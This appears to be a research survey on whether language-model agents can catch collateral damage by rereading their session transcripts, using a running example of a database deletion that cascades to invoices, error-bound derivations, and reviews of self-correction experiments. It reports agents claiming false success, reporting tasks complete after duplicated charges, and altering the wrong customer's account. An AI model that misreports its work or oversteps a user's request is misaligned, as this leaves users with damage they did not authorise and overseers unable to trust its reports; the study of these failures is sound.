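# Self-reflection by language models without fresh observations of the environment

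## Reflection, transcripts and environment state

A large language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. In work on these models, reflection means having a model review its own output and revise it if the review finds a fault. At first, models mostly reviewed answers, such as solutions to maths problems. Many models now also use other software to edit files, change database records, send emails and book flights. A review of that work has to cover what happened to the files and records as well as what the model wrote.

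A model can carry out such a review in two ways. It can reread the record of its own session, or it can check the current state of the files, databases and services it acted on. Rereading takes little time or compute and needs no further access. Checking the current state takes extra calls and time, and the model needs permission to read whatever it wants to check. The question is whether rereading is enough to catch unwanted changes that the model made while doing what the user asked.

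### How a tool-using agent works

An agent, here, is a language model connected to tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database. The model itself only writes text. When it writes a request to use a tool, a surrounding program called the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

*How the agent loop works*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the cycle. The model receives the user's instruction, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. It responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The harness runs the calls and feeds the results back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call, and that response becomes the final report to the user.

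In the page's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. The agent first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the file and the tests. On its third turn, it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On its fourth turn, it makes no tool call and only tells the user that the bug is gone and the tests pass.

The transcript is the record of a session: the instructions, the agent's reasoning and actions, and what its tools returned. It accumulates in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. In a long session, the agent may no longer have the whole transcript. Anthropic's harness replaces older messages with a summary when the window is nearly full, and according to its documentation, specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. A user's early request to leave a folder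 alone could be lost this way. A developer can archive the full transcript beforehand, but the archive helps the agent review its own work only if the agent can open it.

### Why the transcript is a partial record

The environment state is the actual condition of the files, databases and services that the agent can affect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes it from the transcript using the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with the agent telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If no reservation exists, the agent's claim is a false success.

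The agent's own claims are an obvious weakness of a transcript, but tool results are also incomplete, even though they come from outside the model. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to run their internal IT. They define the state at a given moment as every record in every table of the database. After an action, the agent normally receives only the tool's response, such as a success message, an error code or the record it asked for. The response depends on the new state but omits nearly all of that state. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that a successful response does not necessarily confirm the resulting state, and that a field missing from the response may still have changed.

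Some services accept a request first and carry it out later, so an accepted call to copy a file to another site does not establish that the copy has arrived. For this reason, *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) treats accepting an operation and fulfilling the task as separate events. Sometimes the response does not even establish whether the operation took effect. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates this situation deliberately by having the first state-changing call return an ambiguous status, whether or not the operation took effect.

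Tool results can also go out of date. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes them as snapshots, "not live views of external resources". In the paper's example, an agent that maintains an online shop reads a settings file in which free shipping starts at 100. Someone else then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that it does not qualify, because the old threshold is still in its context.

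Liu and colleagues give this a formal definition. Let *o*ᵢ be what the agent received when it read a resource *R* at step *i*. At a later step *j*, the observation is stale if it is still in the agent's context and

*o*ᵢ ≠ readⱼ(*R*),

where readⱼ(*R*) is what a fresh read would return at step *j*. The agent has *o*ᵢ in its transcript. It does not have readⱼ(*R*) unless it performs the read or something notifies it of the change. When the agent itself made the change, the transcript may at least contain the edit, and the agent can work out that its earlier reading no longer holds. It has no such clue about edits by other people and programs.

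### Self-correction, external feedback and re-inspection

Most of the vocabulary used in research on reflection predates the widespread use of agents. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for a model's revision of its own answer without external feedback, which is information from outside the model about its answer or action. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, lists several sources of external feedback, including programs that run the model's code, search engines, human comments and stronger models.

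The survey also counts ground-truth answers, which need separate treatment. An oracle label is the true verdict on an answer, which an experimenter gives to the model or to the procedure around it. A procedure that stops revising as soon as the answer is right uses an oracle label even if the model never reads it. Nobody has such a label in ordinary use, because someone who already knew the right answer would have little need for the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses the same strict sense of "intrinsic", in which one model generates, critiques and revises without tools, oracle labels or human feedback.

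Transcript-only review uses the transcript and the reviewer's general knowledge, with no new query of the environment. It resembles intrinsic self-correction in adding no new outside information, but it does not quite fit that definition, because the transcript already contains external feedback in the form of earlier tool results. A model rereading its solution to a maths problem has the question and its own working, while an agent rereading its session may also have an error message it overlooked or a file listing that contradicts its final report. Poor results on maths problems therefore would not by themselves show that agents gain nothing from rereading. If an agent did spot an overlooked error message, that would not show that rereading can reveal something no tool ever returned.

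Re-inspection is a new query of the environment, made after an action to check its effects. The agent in Anthropic's example re-inspected when it reran the tests after its edit. The result became part of the transcript, where a later transcript-only review could use it. The two kinds of review therefore differ in when the agent gets the information, and an agent that re-inspects as it works leaves a much better record to reread.

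Re-inspection also gives only a partial view, and what it shows depends largely on where the agent looks. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary computer programs, separates three views of a task: the retained record of the run, the current interface, and the persisted state in files, databases and settings. An action log records that the agent attempted an edit, and a fresh screenshot can show the edited text in the window, but only reading the file shows whether the text was saved. Timing also matters, because a read immediately after a call may happen while a slow service is still processing it.

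### Twelve rows deleted

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the inactive customers from a company's database. The agent decides that "inactive" means no login since the start of 2025 and runs this statement:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2025-01-01';`

The database replies: "12 rows deleted".

The reply is short because deletion commands usually return very little. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, *DELETE* returns a count of the deleted rows by default, according to its manual page. If the agent had added a RETURNING clause, which makes the database list the contents of each deleted row, the transcript would contain the twelve customers' names. How an agent phrases its calls therefore partly determines what it can reread.

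The statement names one table but may have changed others. Databases link tables through foreign keys, which are rules such as requiring every invoice to belong to an existing customer. When a program deletes a customer who still has invoices, PostgreSQL can refuse the deletion, delete the invoices too (the CASCADE option), or keep the invoices and clear their reference to the customer, depending on which policy the tables' designer chose.

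A count of changed rows may not include these knock-on changes. SQLite's *Count The Number Of Rows Modified* describes a function in another common database that leaves out rows changed by foreign key actions and by triggers, which are small programs the database runs automatically when data changes. SQLite's *Total Number Of Rows Modified* describes a second function that includes foreign key actions but ignores changes made through other connections to the database. Two tools could report different numbers for the same deletion if their developers used different functions.

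The agent now has several options before it reports to the user:

- It can reread the transcript. There it finds the instruction, its own reading of "inactive", the statement it ran and the number twelve.
- It can query the customers table, to see which customers remain and whether any inactive ones are still there.
- It can query other tables, such as invoices or support tickets, for records that have disappeared or lost their customer.
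- It can compare the present state with a baseline, a record of the state before the action. A backup would do, or a list of customers and invoices that the agent saved before deleting anything.

The first option is transcript-only review, and the other three involve re-inspection. Only the baseline takes preparation, because someone has to record it before the deletion. It matters because the user wants the inactive customers removed and everything else left unchanged, and checking that something is unchanged requires comparing its state before and after. *StateForge* (2026), a method for producing training tasks for agents, likewise defines a successful run as one that makes the required changes while preserving unrelated state.

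### Recorded, inferable and unrecorded damage

Collateral damage is a change that an agent makes without the user's authorization while doing a legitimate task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which measures such changes in office work, distinguishes collateral damage from misuse because the request is harmless and the agent overreaches in trying to fulfil it. For example, if a user wants to cancel one meeting and the agent cancels the whole series, it has done what the user asked but has also cancelled meetings the user wanted to keep. A check that the task is complete can miss this damage.

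To recognise collateral damage, a reviewer needs to know what changed and what the user allowed. Evidence of what the user allowed is mostly in the transcript, which contains the user's instruction. A fresh look at the database might show that forty invoices are gone, but it can't show whether the user wanted them gone. Re-inspection can therefore supplement the transcript but not replace it. If the instruction is also unclear on this point, it is sensible to ask the user.

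How much rereading can achieve depends on how the damage relates to the transcript.

Recorded damage is damage that the transcript shows directly. If the agent typed `>` where it needed `<`, it deleted customers who had logged in recently and kept the inactive ones. A reviewer can find the error by comparing the statement in the transcript with the instruction.

Inferable damage is damage that a reviewer can work out from the transcript and knowledge of how the tool works, although the transcript does not report it. Suppose the agent had earlier read the table definitions, which set CASCADE for invoices, and had run a query showing that the twelve customers had forty invoices in total. A reviewer who knows what CASCADE does can conclude that all forty invoices are gone, even though no tool result mentions their loss.

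Unrecorded damage is damage that the transcript neither shows nor implies, so the same transcript could have arisen without it. Now suppose the agent never looked at the table definitions or the invoices. It would receive "12 rows deleted" if the customers had no invoices, but it could also receive that message if the database had just deleted forty invoices. Gupta and colleagues give an example from office administration, in which an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee. A background rule lowers the security clearance of anyone who holds more than three such items, and a second rule then takes away the items that require a higher clearance. The agent receives only success messages.

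The same lost invoices can fall under any of these categories, depending on the transcript and the reviewer. If the tool listed every row it removed, the transcript would record their loss. A reviewer who knew the two background rules and what the employee already held could infer at least part of the damage. A cautious reviewer may also suspect unrecorded damage because deletions often have knock-on effects. That suspicion is a good reason to look, but it does not establish that anything is missing.

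### The question and the evidence that bears on it

An agent that rereads its transcript without inspecting the environment again can miss collateral damage, either because the transcript lacks the information or because the model overlooks it. A better model might overlook less, but it could address missing information only by inferring more from the same text or by leaving a fuller record in the first place.

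Reasoning about what tools return can partly settle whether a transcript contains the relevant information, but experiments are needed to find out whether models notice it. Tests of intrinsic self-correction are relevant, although a maths answer contains no tool results. Experiments in which a model reflects after consulting the environment show what fresh information adds, provided that the experimenters did not also supply an oracle label. The most direct evidence comes from comparisons in which one reviewer reads the transcript of a run and another inspects the state it left behind, although a comparison that scores only task completion can miss damage elsewhere. It also matters whether agents re-inspect the environment when they can, and whether they look in the right place. Benchmarks and incident reports can indicate how much of the damage done by agents was recorded in the transcript,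 could be inferred from it, or was missing from it, and so how often rereading could have revealed the damage.

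## What a transcript can and cannot establish

### Identical transcripts

In the example of the twelve deleted customers, the transcript can be the same whether or not the database also removed forty invoices. A reviewer with only that transcript will report damage in both cases or in neither, apart from randomness in how it produces its answer.

A little notation makes this exact. Let *q*(*t*) be the probability that the reviewer reports damage after reading transcript *t*. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. But the reviewer never sees the database, so once *t* is fixed, *q*(*t*) cannot depend on what happened there:

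P(report | *t*, damage) = P(report | *t*, no damage) = *q*(*t*).

Among runs with this transcript, the detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate. A reviewer that flags 80% of the damaging runs also flags 80% of the harmless ones, so we can't judge from its detection rate alone whether it can distinguish them.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit for agents about to act. In its running example, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the airline may have one or two reservations under that name. Suppose every search the agent may run returns results with the same distribution in both situations. Then any agent is exactly as likely to cancel without asking when there are two reservations as when there is one. The proof relies only on the agent choosing each step from what it has received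 so far, so the same reasoning applies to a reviewer's verdict. The paper also proves that if an added check, such as an extra line in the prompt or a separate verifier, works from the same information, it reduces cancellations made without asking by the same amount in both situations.

Real transcripts of damaging and harmless runs often overlap only partly. For these cases Zhao and colleagues use the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all sets of transcripts, between the probability that a damaging run produces a transcript in the set and the probability that a harmless run does. This distance limits the gap between a reviewer's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. If the distance is 0.05, the detection rate can be at most five percentage points higher.

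### The lowest possible error rate

A reviewer can always raise its detection rate by reporting damage more often, so a fair measure has to count false alarms too. Let *p* be the share of runs with transcript *t* that did damage. A reviewer that always reports damage after reading *t* is wrong in a share 1 − *p* of those runs, and one that never does is wrong in a share *p*. Choosing at random gives an error rate between the two. The best available is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, and averaging over all the transcripts that can occur gives

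lowest error rate = E[ min( P(damage | *T*), P(no damage | *T*) ) ],

where *T* is the transcript and E stands for the average. Statisticians call this the Bayes error.

A more capable reviewer can get closer to this bound by reading a deletion statement more accurately, using more knowledge of what databases do, or better estimating how often a given kind of command goes wrong. It reaches the bound once it picks the likelier answer for every transcript. Any remaining errors come from runs that look the same in its input but have different correct answers, so reading that input more skillfully cannot remove them. An actual model may be far from the bound, so the formula does not measure how well any particular model reviews its work.

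The bound also depends on what counts as input. If a model has notes from an earlier session about this company's tables, the probabilities should be conditional on those notes as well as the transcript. If missing a loss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should minimise expected harm rather than the number of errors, which means reporting damage whenever *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). This changes the threshold for reporting damage but doesn't improve the reviewer's ability to tell the cases apart.

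### One hundred deletions

Suppose agents at 100 companies run the deletion from the running example and all 100 transcripts are identical. The numbers are invented. At 15 companies, the tables use the CASCADE rule for invoices. At 10 of these, the deleted customers had forty invoices, which are now gone. At the other 5, they had none. The remaining 85 companies use a rule that blocks the deletion of any customer who still has invoices, so the deletion succeeded there only because the customers had none. All the users wanted their invoices kept.

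Databases do return replies like this. On a PostgreSQL mailing list, Moller (2011), in *psql reports back wrong number of affected rows*, described deleting one row that five others depended on. The database deleted all six and returned "DELETE 1". Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, answered that the count covers the rows the statement deleted from the table and that "Cascade effects are not relevant." Another participant, David Johnston, defended this design because a user who saw "DELETE 1000" after a cascade could not tell whether the statement had matched one row, as intended, or a thousand by mistake. He thought a separate notice about the cascaded rows would be more helpful. A reader could easily take the phrase "the number of rows deleted" in PostgreSQL's manual to include those rows.

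A reviewer that has only these transcripts makes the fewest errors by never reporting damage. It is then wrong about 10 companies in 100, which matches the bound of min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.1. Reporting damage every time catches all ten losses but also raises 90 false alarms, which would make sense only if missing a loss were more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Reporting damage in a random tenth of cases does worse than never reporting it, because on average it catches one loss and raises nine false alarms.

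Suppose the agent counts the invoices after the deletion and gets 4,310. It would get the same number whether forty of 4,350 invoices had disappeared or there had been 4,310 all along. If companies' invoice totals differ by thousands, the count is almost no help in telling these cases apart. The best policy is still never to report, which still produces ten errors. An extreme count could be a clue, such as zero invoices at a company that has traded for years. Extra information can never raise the lowest possible error rate, but it doesn't always lower it.

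If the agent also counted the invoices before the deletion, it can compare 4,350 with 4,310 and find that forty are missing. With both counts it gets all 100 cases right, provided that nobody else changes the invoices between the counts. If a colleague adds forty invoices in that time, the totals match and the agent misses the loss. A saved list of invoice numbers would be a better baseline, because the agent could check whether each old invoice still exists. It would need a separate baseline to check whether the same cascade also deleted support tickets.

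| Information and policy | Losses caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Errors (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only, never report damage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Transcript only, always report damage | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Transcript only, report at random one time in ten | 1 on average | 9 on average | 18 on average |
| Transcript plus invoice count afterwards, best policy | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Transcript with table definitions, report whenever CASCADE applies | 10 | 5 | 5 |
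| Invoice counts before and after, report any fall | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the row about table definitions, the agent had read the database's schema, its description of tables and rules, earlier in the session, so the 100 transcripts are no longer identical. Fifteen contain the CASCADE rule, and in two thirds of those the invoices are gone, so the best policy is to report damage in all fifteen. The other 85 contain the rule that refuses such deletions, so the successful reply means that no invoices were lost. The lowest error rate is 0.15 × 1/3 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.05, half the previous rate, although the reviewer still makes no new query.

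If the agent had also looked up how many invoices the twelve customers had, the reviewer could work out the outcome in every case. The starting state, the actions and the rules of the system determine the final state, as long as nothing else intervenes. The scorer in *Task Success Is Not Enough* can work from transcripts because it also has the initial state, the tool rules and the list of authorized writes.

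An agent that recorded no baseline can still read the table definitions after the deletion, which in this example is far more useful than counting invoices. It could also look for gaps in the invoice numbers, or for a backup that somebody else made. A new observation helps only if the agent checks something that differs between the damaged and undamaged databases.

### Where unrecorded damage comes from

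SQLite's ordinary row count leaves out changes made by cascades, as in the running example, and by triggers. A log of changes may also omit cascaded changes. In older versions of MySQL, the storage component InnoDB carried out cascades internally. Oracle, MySQL's developer, explains that these changes were invisible to the layer that handles SQL statements. They were also missing from the binary log, which other systems use to copy changes, when it was set to record changes row by row. According to the manual for version 9.7, MySQL still writes no separate entries for cascaded changes when InnoDB handles the foreign keys. An agent that checked that log after deleting customers could therefore miss the invoices, even though it had made a new query.

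Incomplete output can lead an agent to change the wrong thing. Zhao and colleagues tested this in tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers of a simulated shop. One of its tools looks up a customer by name and zip code and returns only the first match. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request, and placed the added customer first in the store's records. Thirteen agents then changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whether they had the right person. Nothing in the lookup's result indicated that another match existed. But the wrong account contained none of the orders the user was asking about, so a careful reviewer might infer some of these errors from the transcript.

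To see how common such tools are, Zhao and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. About two in five of the tools that limit their results, among those from toolkits and servers built for agents, don't indicate that more records exist. But nearly all of them have a limit of at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would usually both appear. Tools that return only the first match were rarer, and three of the four clear examples were in benchmarks.

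Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for a similar problem in 15 scientific databases and other resources that agents reach through a system called ToolUniverse. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but returned a result that was incomplete, altered or otherwise unsuitable, without adequate notice. The most frequent fault was missing data or fields. They noticed that the agent usually disclosed obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not disclose that results might be truncated. They chose the test cases because documentation or code suggested a fault, so the count cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen. The cases mostly involve retrieving information, where a faulty result does damage only if someone acts on it.

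A successful reply can also be true but leave out something important. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) uses simulated services in which, among other faults, the network sometimes delivers a request twice. The agent asks once to charge a customer, the service charges the customer twice, and the agent receives an ordinary success message. Across all the faults tested, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. Some of those duplicates came from the agent's own retries, which the transcript would show, but when the network repeats a request, the transcript shows only one attempt.

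Sometimes the reply is obviously ambiguous, which at least gives the agent a reason to check. After ambiguous replies in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, some agents neither made a query that would have shown whether the operation had taken effect nor retried it. They completed 52 of 119 tasks when the operation had taken effect and none of 116 when it had not. Those tasks required the operation, so an agent that carried on without checking could succeed only if it had already worked. Retrying without checking carries the opposite risk, because if the first call worked, the customer may now have two tickets or two refunds.

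Other people and programs can also change the state during a session. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists such conflicting changes among four common failures in distributed systems, along with timeouts after the service has begun its work, delays before a change becomes visible, and operations that only partly succeed. In the running example, the agent might list the inactive customers and then delete them by customer number. If one of them logs in between the two steps, the agent deletes an active customer, and its transcript is the same as if nobody had logged in.

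Delayed effects also limit re-inspection. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) gives the example of an agent clicking a web page button that schedules work for later. The normal reply to the click shows neither that the application has saved the change nor that it has finished. Copying a file to another site raises the same problem. In *FinalityBench* (2026), a payments benchmark, agents can query an authoritative log with no reading delay. If a payment has not yet settled, even this query returns "unknown", because there is no outcome yet.

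Li proves that an agent that checks before retrying can still charge a customer twice. Suppose a request to charge a customer times out. In one case the service never carries it out, and in the other it does so after a delay *δ*. New charges take a time *λ* to show up in searches. An agent that always finishes the job within a time *T* in the first case must resend the request within *T*. If *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, every search before the agent resends returns the same result in both cases, so the agent also resends in the second case and the customer pays twice.

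The identical-transcripts argument still applies here, even though the transcript now includes the results of fresh checks. If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long before checking. Otherwise, if the service accepts idempotency keys, the agent can attach one to its request. An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

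### What prior knowledge and suspicion can do

One could object that models can draw on more than the transcript, since they have learned how databases and other tools usually behave from a great deal of documentation and code. A model may have learned, for example, that companies often link invoices to customers, and that deleting one record can also delete the records linked to it.

This is true, and the bound already allows for it. Such knowledge helps the reviewer estimate *p*, the share of runs with this transcript that did damage. In the example, a perfectly informed reviewer could work out that *p* is 10%, but it would need information about the particular database to identify the ten companies that had lost their invoices.

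In the reservation experiments by Zhao and colleagues, newer models were much better than earlier ones at using a sign that another reservation existed, but no better when there was no sign. When two reservations matched and the search returned one of them with a count of two, 23 of 36 earlier models cancelled the one they could see in more than half of runs. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always opened the second reservation and then never cancelled. But when the search returned only the first match, with no count or warning, these three cancelled in 93% to 100% of runs, about as often as when there really was only one reservation. The tool's description also gave them no reason to suspect that its results were incomplete.

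A transcript can still justify suspicion, even if it proves nothing. A reviewer who reads "12 rows deleted" could warn the user that linked invoices may be gone. That warning would be honest at all 100 companies and might prompt someone to check. It is less useful as a verdict on whether invoices were lost, since 90 of the companies have lost nothing.

Zhao and colleagues also added a note to the search result warning that only the first match was shown and that others might exist. The three newer models then cancelled in fewer than 15% of runs, whether there were two reservations or one. The note prevented mistaken cancellations, but it also stopped the agents from cancelling when the request was clear. The earlier models responded similarly when instructed in the prompt to ask the user whenever a description fitted several records. For most of them, this instruction reduced cancellations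 with a single reservation by more than 20 percentage points. With the instruction and only the first match visible, every model acted about as often with two records as with one, to within nine percentage points.

Suspicion is much more useful when the agent can check it. At the 100 companies, an agent could read every company's table definitions and then look for lost invoices only at the fifteen that use CASCADE. Transcripts also differ in how much suspicion they warrant. Deleting rows from a table of customers is riskier than clearing a temporary table that the agent created a minute earlier. If checking takes a lot of work, reviewing the transcript can help decide where to check first.

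### An experiment with paired runs

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests the argument directly, using a simulated customer-support desk that handles refunds. A fixed script, rather than a language model, played the agent and followed the correct procedure. It verified the customer, looked up the order, read the refund policy, checked eligibility, issued the refund or passed the case to a person, and replied to the customer.

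A program then introduced one fault into a correct run and replayed the run in a fresh copy of the environment, so that the tool results were real responses to the altered calls. The test set had 50 runs for each of six fault types, plus 100 correct runs. In four of the types, the final reply to the customer did not change. For example, the agent might issue a refund without checking eligibility, or refund more than the policy allowed, and then send the original reply.

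Mohammadi used language models to judge the runs. One judge received only the customer's request and the final reply, while the other received every step, including the tool calls and their results. The main comparison used the same model for both judges, the fairly small Qwen2.5 14B, with random sampling turned off.

Four types of fault left the reply unchanged. The judge that saw only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with these faults, depending on the type, but these rates are not evidence that it detected the faults. Mohammadi also had it assess the correct counterparts of 151 of these runs, and in every pair it gave both runs the same verdict, stated confidence and explanation.

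The apparent detections were false alarms that happened to fall on faulty runs. The judge tended to flag certain kinds of reply, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so fault types that the program could place only in refund cases seemed easier to detect. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the detection rates on these faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and the verdicts still did not differ between faulty and correct runs. In a further test, the judge was told to check each step although it had only the reply, and its verdicts differed in one of 200 pairs. Mohammadi attributes this to small random variations in running the model.

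The judge that received every step flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. When it received every step but had to assess only the final reply, the share of faulty runs it flagged was 69 percentage points higher than the share of correct runs, down from 100.

The result for the reply-only judge was bound to come out roughly this way, as Mohammadi acknowledges, because its input was the same in both halves of each pair. The result applies only to judges without tools, retrieval or access to the environment state, and it concerns a much shorter record than a transcript. Every injected fault changed the list of steps, so the experiment included no damage that was missing from the full transcript and can't be used to estimate how common such damage is. It does show how misleading a detection rate can be unless the same reviewer also assesses matching runs without the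 fault.

The judge did not always use the full transcript when it had it. In one of the two fault types that changed the reply, the program added an invented promise or claim, such as that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge that saw every step consistently flagged one of the four invented sentences, which offered a voucher as an apology, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

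## Tests of models revising their answers with no outside feedback

Mohammadi's judge missed most of the invented promises even when it had the full transcript. Experiments on intrinsic self-correction mostly measure this kind of failure. A school maths problem, for example, contains everything needed to check its solution, so a model that rereads a wrong solution and keeps it is not lacking information.

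### Answer, critique, revise

Most later work on the subject responds to a 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues. They had a model answer a question, gave it an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," and then had it answer the question again with its own critique in the prompt. They allowed at most two rounds of critique and revision, so a question took up to five calls to the model.

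In one of their examples, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent friends and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives $18. When it critiqued this answer, it calculated 12 bags and corrected the total to $24.

Such successes were in the minority. The table gives the percentage of questions that the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as of August 2023 answered correctly. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and the models had to answer them from memory.

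| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, with oracle labels | Revised twice, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases when the procedure used oracle labels to stop as soon as an answer matched the answer key, but fell in all six when the model had to decide without them whether to keep its answer.

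Huang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, and a preview of GPT-4 Turbo from November of that year. After two rounds, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90% on the maths problems, and Llama 2 fell from 62% to 36.5%. Only GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets, which each have more than a thousand questions. The other models answered samples of 200, so GPT-4 Turbo's loss amounts to three questions and could be chance, but Llama 2's loss of 51 questions is too large to be chance.

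GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that these models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

### Answers fixed and answers broken

Revision can raise or lower accuracy, and simple bookkeeping shows which. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model first answers correctly, *f* the share of its wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that revision breaks. Afterwards, the correct answers are the right ones it kept, *a*(1 − *b*), plus the wrong ones it fixed, (1 − *a*)*f*. Together these give

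new accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*.

A model with *a* = 0.90, *f* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05 would get 900 of 1,000 questions right at first. Revision would fix 20 of the 100 wrong answers but break 45 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy would fall to 0.875, even though the model is four times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to break a given right one.

Revision breaks even when the two changes cancel out, so that (1 − *a*)*f* = *ab*, or

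*b* = *f*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

In the example, that is 0.022, so the model can spoil about one right answer in 45 without lowering its accuracy. This limit is stricter for models whose first answers are more accurate. If the model had started at 50% accuracy, it could have spoiled one in five.

With an oracle label, the model never revises a right answer, so *b* is zero. In the example, accuracy would then rise to 0.92 instead of falling to 0.875, even though the model would be no better at recognising errors.

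Using the label to decide when to stop revising also lets repeated guessing raise accuracy. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose a program replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, stopping once the answer matched the label. In two rounds it would try two of the four remaining options, fixing half of the wrong answers on average. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it reached using its own critiques.

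Huang and colleagues traced several earlier reports of success to the use of correct-answer labels. In one, RCI, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and improves its output, used the answer key to decide when to stop. Another was an experiment that used such labels with Reflexion, a method that otherwise gets its feedback mostly from an environment.

### Weak first prompts and the cost of extra calls

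Self-Refine, another well-known method from 2023, has a model alternate between writing feedback on a draft and revising it. The critics object mainly to its first prompt rather than to oracle labels, since it normally stops when the model's own feedback points out no problem. But *MAF* (2023), which proposes a rival method, also reports results for Self-Refine with an "Oracle Verifier", and these are inflated in the way just described. *MAF* also found that making a model keep refining a solution that is already right lowers accuracy, as happened with Self-Refine on one benchmark.

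In a writing task from the Self-Refine experiments, much of the gain from revision came from telling the model what the task was. The model had to use all of 20 to 30 given concepts in a text, but the prompt for the first draft did not clearly require this. The feedback prompt had the model look for missing concepts, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-3.5 and wrote the requirement into the first prompt. The first draft then covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision with the Self-Refine prompts lowered this to 75.1%.

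*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found similar weaknesses in other parts of Self-Refine. For example, the model received worked examples with wrong labels, but only for its first answer. By the survey's standard, a test is fair only if the first answer is the best the model can give with the information available to the correction step. Otherwise, an improvement may only show that the first prompt was poor.

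Revision also requires extra model calls, which could be used in other ways. In self-consistency, for example, a model answers the same question several times and a program takes the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with single answers, 83.0% with debate using nine responses per question, and 88.2% with self-consistency using nine independent answers.

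They did not run the same comparison for a single model revising its own answer, but the figures allow a rough one. A vote over three answers gave 82.5%, while one round of self-critique, which also takes three calls, gave 75.1%. The two results come from versions of GPT-3.5 three months apart, with nearly the same accuracy on single answers. For a maths problem, then, voting over three fresh answers was probably a better use of the calls than asking the model to criticise its own answer.

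A vote of this kind is hard to apply to an agent that has already acted, because it requires several independent attempts at the same task. Trying nine times to delete the inactive customers might do harm, whereas answering a maths problem nine times does not.

### A model as its own checker

A maths benchmark tests finding errors and repairing them together. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) separated the two by replacing parts of the procedure. They tested GPT-4 on problems where a short program can check any proposed solution, and first presented these experiments in 2023.

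In the Game of 24, the model uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to linked points so that no two neighbours match. In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of moves to rearrange a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with its familiar vocabulary disguised.

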